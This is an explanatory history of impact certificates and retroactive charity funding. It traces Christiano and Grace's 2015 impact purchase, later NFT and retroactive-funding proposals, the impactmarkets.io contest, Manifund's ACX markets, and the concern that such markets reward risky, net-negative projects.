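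The first three rounds provided few such comparisons. The organisers used different methods even for the two most similar projects, both local groups. They valued EA Madison by the hours people spent there and EA Melbourne by what the surrounding community had achieved. At Madison's rate of $20 an hour, Melbourne's $70,000 would represent 3,500 hours of attention, seventy times Madison's total. The difference might be reasonable if the people in Melbourne became much more committed, since Christiano and Grace said the hourly value depended on who took part. But that also means one group's figure could not be used to price the other.

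Christiano and Grace asked readers to criticise their estimates, and one reader wanted to know more about the projects they had rejected. Another worried that public criticism would discourage applicants. For round 3 they opened a comment thread for each project whose applicant had agreed, and used the threads to record trades and discuss valuations.

Hoffman, in *Minimum viable impact purchases*, doubted that comparing such different projects was practical without a credible evaluator. His example was weighing malaria nets against political lobbying and research on superintelligence. Large funders already seemed to lack the capacity to evaluate everything they might support. He suggested starting instead with what a funder would have paid for the project in advance. If that amount was $30,000 for a year's research, the finished work was twice as good as expected, and the payment came two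 years later than a grant would have, the fair price at 8% annual interest would be $30,000 × 2 × 1.08², or $69,984.

Hoffman's approach avoids having to express nets and research in a common unit, but someone still has to judge whether the work was twice as good as expected. He acknowledged that it relied on common-sense estimates of what a project should cost, whereas the impact purchase had tried to use a market. His approach is most practical for a funder who already knows a field and wants more work in it.

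### How far AI risk figured

None of the three projects that Christiano and Grace bought in these rounds was research on AI risk, though some of the submissions were related to it. The translations included work by Yudkowsky and by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had written about the dangers of superintelligence, and Fabiano's chapter defended a version of an idea that Yudkowsky had used to argue that AI could be dangerous. The projects they bought were indirectly connected to AI risk. For instance, MIRI was one of the organisations whose matching drives might benefit from Kuhn's post.

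This outcome came about despite the organisers' interest in AI, and their method may have contributed to it. One can value outreach by counting people and estimating how much each will give, but there is no comparable starting point for valuing a philosophical argument. Christiano and Grace noted in *Impact Purchase* that many submissions were for EA outreach and that these were the cheapest, even after they discounted for uncertainty about who deserved the credit.

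The money may have helped Carey move towards AI. He said it would give him a little more financial stability while he taught himself machine learning and prepared his next career step. Any such benefit would come from paying him in particular, and would be separate from the work in Melbourne that Christiano and Grace had valued.

### The missing results

The surviving forum posts do not identify what the organisers bought in rounds 4 and 5. An AI-generated abstract of Christiano and Grace's *Rounds 1* (2015), a results page from the programme's website, reports purchases in all five rounds and mentions translation as well as blog posts and outreach. No translation sold in the first three rounds, so one may have sold later, or the abstract may include submissions that were never bought.

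The organisers had used $3,000 of their budget by the end of round 3, and *Final Round of the Impact Purchase* put the total at $5,000 in mid-December. That leaves $2,000 for rounds 4 and 5, which matches the original schedule of $1,000 a round. They planned to spend the other $5,000 in December, but no list of purchases from the final round has turned up, and it is unknown how much of the money they spent.

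## What did the purchase lead to?

Christiano returned to the subject in October 2019 with a proposal for charities that were still operating. A charity would divide all the good it would ever do into shares, announce what it thought they were worth in total, and give each donor new shares at that price. If a charity chose a figure of $100 million, someone who donated $500,000 would hold 0.5/100.5 of its impact, just under 0.5%, and everyone else's fraction would shrink slightly. Choosing a higher figure would let the charity give away less of the credit but make it harder to raise money.

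Christiano described this scheme as similar to certificates of impact, although a charity could adopt it without them. He and Grace had tried to design the 2015 auction's rules to encourage honesty, but he did not try to do so here. He acknowledged that nobody would have an outside incentive to be honest, and meant the shares to help donors and staff whose aims already largely agreed. He thought an experiment with the idea would probably fail, as most experiments do.

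Another EA Forum post, from around February 2019, proposed "impact prizes" as an alternative to certificates of impact. Both posts responded to Christiano's 2014 proposal. There is less evidence that the 2015 purchases influenced either post.

### Tokens and retroactive funding

In 2021, readers commenting on *Certificates of impact* discussed selling certificates as non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique blockchain entries that record who owns something. NFTs were fashionable and the software already existed, but speculators who knew nothing about the work might make the prices meaningless. One commenter had turned down "one or two" requests to buy the impact of their own work because they were unsure whether it was wise to give up such a nebulous right permanently.

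This commenter suggested a token that anyone could take from its owner by paying more than the owner had paid. Suppose someone buys the token for a blog post for 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. A second buyer pays 1.1, of which 1 goes back to the first buyer and 0.1 to the author. A third pays 10, which refunds the second buyer and gives the author another 8.9. The author has now received 10 ether and no buyer has made a profit, so speculators have no reason to buy.

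Another commenter objected that a price that can only rise cannot reflect bad news. If a project is equally likely to be worth $0 or $2, its token might reach $1 and stay there even after everyone learns the project was worthless. People who spot good work early would also earn nothing for it. The first commenter replied that certificates should pay for past performance, not double as bets on the future. The 2015 purchase was closer to this view, but most later projects tried to bring in investors.

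The largest sale of 2021 took place in May, when Noora Health, which runs educational programmes for mothers of newborns in South Asia, auctioned an NFT with a list price of $2.5 million. Paul Graham, a technology entrepreneur and long-time supporter of the organisation, won with a bid of 1,337 ether, then worth $5.23 million, more than 500 times the budget of the impact purchase. According to EA Forum's *Certificate of impact*, the bidders were paying for the prospect of future impact, whereas an impact purchase transfers past impact. In that respect Graham's payment was closer to an ordinary donation, and no documented link connects the sale to the 2015 programme.

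In July 2021, a group working with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed "retroactive public goods funding". An organisation called the Results Oracle would assess finished projects and reward the valuable ones. It could pay the people responsible or use the money to guarantee a minimum price for a project's token. Anyone who bought the token early would then be betting on how much the Oracle would award. Christiano's malaria vaccine example has the same arrangement, with a philanthropist in place of the Oracle. Both proposals later influenced Manifund, though their resemblance does not prove that Christiano influenced the 2021 proposal.

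### impactmarkets.io and its contest

A small team called Impact Markets launched the first version of impactmarkets.io in May 2022. Its design included early investors, whom the 2015 purchase had left out, and the final buyer was a "retroactive funder", who pays only for finished work. The team estimated that a funder who expects a tenth of its grants to succeed could cut its work by a factor of ten, because it would need to examine only the successes.

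The funder would not save money in the same way. If ten projects cost $1,000 each and one succeeds, the investors need to be paid about $10,000 for that one to break even. The funder gets more for its money only if investors choose better than it would have, or find projects it would never have heard of. The team expected this because investors would have different backgrounds and contacts from those of existing grantmakers.

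The team's first live test was a contest for EA Forum articles, held without investors for legal reasons. Dawn Drescher, one of the founders, described it in Impact Markets' *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest*. It is unconfirmed whether she is Telofy, the forum user who tried to sell a GiveDirectly donation in 2015.

The judges set prices by estimating what it would have cost them to commission an equally good article. This was close to Hoffman's suggestion of starting from what a funder would have paid in advance, and it avoided the long chains of guesses that Christiano and Grace had used. The team then offered to buy 20% of each winning article, the share at which the offers roughly used up the budget, whose size Drescher did not give. Nine articles received offers, on subjects ranging from training health workers to a shortage of plant-based meat factories. Most authors accepted, and one bargained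 for a higher price. The team split the shares equally with Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction-market site Manifold Markets.

The contest accepted articles published up to a month before it began. The team expected about 40% of entries to be new, but only 3 of the 20 valid entries were. Drescher was fairly sure that the contest had helped bring about those three, but the other 17 would have appeared without it. Readers had raised the same problem in 2015, when Christiano and Grace were buying work from 2014.

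Drescher concluded that early investors were essential. She argued that an author who sells shares cheaply before starting work probably needs the money, so the sale is evidence that the project would not have happened otherwise. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who was going to do the work anyway might also sell early to avoid the risk of earning nothing. But a funder still learns more from an early sale than from buying an article that has been online for a month.

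The team later moved away from certificates and renamed its platform from AI Safety Impact Markets to the AI Safety GiveWiki. Donors record their past gifts there, and evaluators judge how the projects turned out. Donors who backed successful projects early get a higher score, which gives their choices more weight in the site's recommendations. They therefore earn reputation instead of money. About 50 donors with a combined $614,401 to give had said they wanted to use the recommendations, although the team thought the recommendations would probably redirect less than 10% of that money. Only 14 users were trying to influence the recommendations. It is unclear whether the site was still active in 2025 or 2026.

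### Manifund's markets

The best-documented influence of the 2015 experiment is on Manifund, a charitable offshoot of Manifold Markets. Manifund's *Impact certificates* lists *Why certificates?*, from the impact purchase's website, as further reading. *What happened to impact markets* (2026), a first-person history evidently written by Chen, credits Christiano's and Buterin's proposals. The proposals "entranced" Chen and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). Chen thought Alexander disliked choosing grant winners himself.

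Manifund sold certificates by auction before the work began. Suppose a team needs at least $5,000. Investors offer $1,000 at a valuation of $10,000, $3,000 at $8,000, $2,000 at $6,000 and $3,000 at $5,000. Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until all the shares are sold. The first three bids total $6,000, which buys the whole project at a valuation of $6,000, so those three investors all buy at that valuation and the fourth gets no shares. As in 2015, everyone who trades gets the same rate, but here the buyers compete.

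Alexander and Manifold tried the system on forecasting projects in March 2023, promising to spend at least $20,000 on successful ones. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and their median estimate became the offer for its certificate. At those prices, only one project made money. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total payout to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*.

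The biggest winner was Max Morawski's course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. He had expected about 10 students and got 60. An investor who had bought the entire project for $300 received $7,500. Morawski had kept no shares, so he received nothing from the project's rise in value. Alexander invited him to ask for reimbursement of some of his other expenses.

The course again showed how hard it is to price outreach. Alexander supposed that it would run for three years and that 5% of the students, or nine people, would become committed. He guessed that about four of them would not otherwise have joined, and that two of those four would each produce about $100,000 of charitable value. These estimates imply a total of $200,000, although he wrote $100,000. Most of the judges chose a figure between $5,000 and $10,000.

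Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. The mechanism had worked, but investors often failed to predict what the judges would want. Their largest investment, $8,000, subsidised markets on the prediction site Polymarket, but the judges saw little use for the subsidies. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style display of forecasts, because its creator valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway, and the judges valued it at $6,000. Alexander pointed out that an ordinary grant could have covered its costs.

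Another project, an impact market for investigative journalism in India, was still unfinished when the judges met. One judge recommended $50,000, but the median recommendation was $1,000. Alexander thought he had failed the project's founder, Devansh Mehta, because the judges were again guessing about the future. He let Mehta and his main investor choose between taking $1,000 immediately and waiting for a later valuation, which could be anything from nothing to $10,000.

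Manifund rated its 2023 certificates 7 out of 10, but its next programmes were discouraging. From November 2023 to February 2024, it ran a market for projects that served the Manifold community and paid $16,000 to 12 of them. It made offers each month, as Christiano and Grace had planned to do, but nobody accepted one before the final round because the offers covered only work already done. The evaluators also lost interest over time. The best projects had received no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well.

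The 2024 ACX Grants market was more ambitious. Alexander first awarded $1.35 million in ordinary grants to 33 projects, and applicants he had turned down could then look for investors. According to *Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024*, five grantmaking programmes that together gave away roughly $5–33 million a year agreed to consider buying certificates for successful projects. They would value each project as if considering a grant for something certain to succeed. The 2023 market had been limited to wealthy investors, but this one was open to anyone. In exchange, Astral Codex Ten warned, investors could only give their proceeds to charity.

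Investors backed 12 projects with about $50,000 in total. Interest was so low that Manifund recruited 24 people and gave each $500 from a donor to invest. They enjoyed it, but many found the rules confusing and some disliked being asked to seek profits. The market also started at a disadvantage because Alexander had already funded the most obviously good applications. The five programmes were due to reward successful projects in 2025, but no record of any payments has turned up, and without them nobody can tell whether the investors chose well.

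After these rounds, Manifund wrote that it was "less excited by impact certs than before". It had struggled to interest investors and had not found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions.

### Where the idea stood in 2026

Early in 2026, the *What happened to impact markets* author proposed a session on the subject at a conference. Nobody signed up, though the speakers included Christiano, Alexander and Oliver Habryka, who had sold shares in his wrap parties in 2015.

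The author still considered impact markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale, but admitted that Manifund's plan to prove their worth through small tests "didn't pan out". Small markets were too complicated for the sums involved, and few people had both the time and the skill to judge early projects. Language models might reduce the cost of pricing unusual assets. Another solution was to set up ordinary companies instead of charities. Small funders could buy shares, large funders could pay for results, and established law would settle who owned what.

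A reader complained that impact markets mostly pay for work that would have happened anyway, and that they motivate nobody unless the rewards are certain. The reply, under *What happened to impact markets?*, conceded that Manifund had never done "really large retro funding". So even the largest experiments had left mostly untested the reader's second point, which Kuhn had made in 2015.

Manifund's page about certificates was still online in 2026, but there is no sign of a new round after 2024. Manifund's main activities were a public platform for grant applications and "regranting", in which chosen individuals decide how to give away a budget. It also planned demonstrations of impact markets with pretend money. Its newsletter, *The Fox Says*, reported on an attempt to compare the cost-effectiveness of YouTube channels about AI safety, which continues the evaluation work of 2015 without the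 purchases. Neither Manifund nor the impactmarkets.io team appears to run an active market in certificates for real money.

### The danger of rewarding harmful projects

In June 2022, *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* raised a more serious problem than low interest for markets with investors. A certificate for a disastrous project is worth nothing, the same as one for a project that had no effect. Investors therefore share in the gains if a risky project turns out well but do not pay for the damage if it turns out badly.

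Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million worth of good and a 90% chance of doing $1 million worth of harm. On average it does $800,000 worth of harm. But if a funder will pay full value for a success, the certificate is worth $100,000 to an investor beforehand, so the investor could knowingly finance the project and expect to profit.

Short selling, or betting that a certificate's price will fall, does not help here, although a commenter on Christiano's 2014 post had suggested it for people who disapproved of a project. The price does not include the project's harm, so anyone who bets against the certificate at less than $100,000 loses money on average, however harmful they expect the project to be.

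Christiano had accepted this point in 2014, when discussing what should happen to the certificate for saving someone who turned out to be an axe murderer. He agreed that his system offered "no protection against people doing bad things" and relied on the law and other existing safeguards for that. Another reader immediately worried about risky technology and big political changes, where the law may offer little help. The 2022 post credits Ryan Carey, who had sold shares in EA Melbourne, as probably the first to identify the danger from investors. The post seems to be by a forum user called Ofer and someone called Owen, presumably Cotton-Barratt, who had bought certificates in 2015.

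The impactmarkets.io team had already proposed a partial solution. Retroactive funders would pay no more than a project's expected value before its outcome was known, so a reckless gamble would earn nothing even if it succeeded. The 2022 post gives several reasons to doubt this. Success makes a gamble look wiser than it was. Some funders will ignore the rule, and since a certificate goes to the highest bidder, careful funders cannot stop a careless one from rewarding a reckless project. The founders of a market also have a conflict of interest, because they might later sell the impact of having created it. The post calls for all funding for creating such markets to come in advance.

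The team replied that prizes already create these incentives without routinely causing catastrophes, and that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already reward whatever they like. It doubted that many investors would bet on a reckless funder who might never appear. It also said it could remove certificates from its platform, cap their value, limit resale or shut the site down. It cancelled plans for another contest in July and offered Ofer and Owen places on a committee to review projects. In the contest itself, Drescher withheld payment for one article that she thought might do slightly more harm than good.

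Other commenters wanted to make participants pay for damage. One suggested that they put down a deposit, which a funder could destroy if the project proved harmful. A deposit large enough to cover a disaster would also deter useful projects, and someone would have to estimate the possible harm beforehand. Another proposal was compulsory insurance. If a project were equally likely to save one life or kill two, the insurer would charge for the possible deaths, so the market would have to price the danger. But the person running the project would need to buy the policy before starting, when few people expect to sell their impact.

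For the 2024 ACX market, Alexander chose to screen projects. In his call for applications, reproduced on a *Manifund* archive page, he promised to remove projects that risked severe harm and to discourage the final buyers from rewarding any that had looked dangerous in advance. He considered AI safety and EA community-building especially risky in this respect. He was also most reluctant to fund those fields himself, so applications in them were more likely than others to end up on the market. Screening has a drawback: someone must predict which projects will go wrong, and retroactive funding was supposed to make such predictions less necessary.

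Screening individual projects may not be enough if the market as a whole favours the wrong kind of work. A commenter on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* who was designing certificate markets expected current designs to make the AI alignment problem worse. Progress in AI consists largely of knowledge and software that many people can use, which these markets reward, while the harm might come much later.
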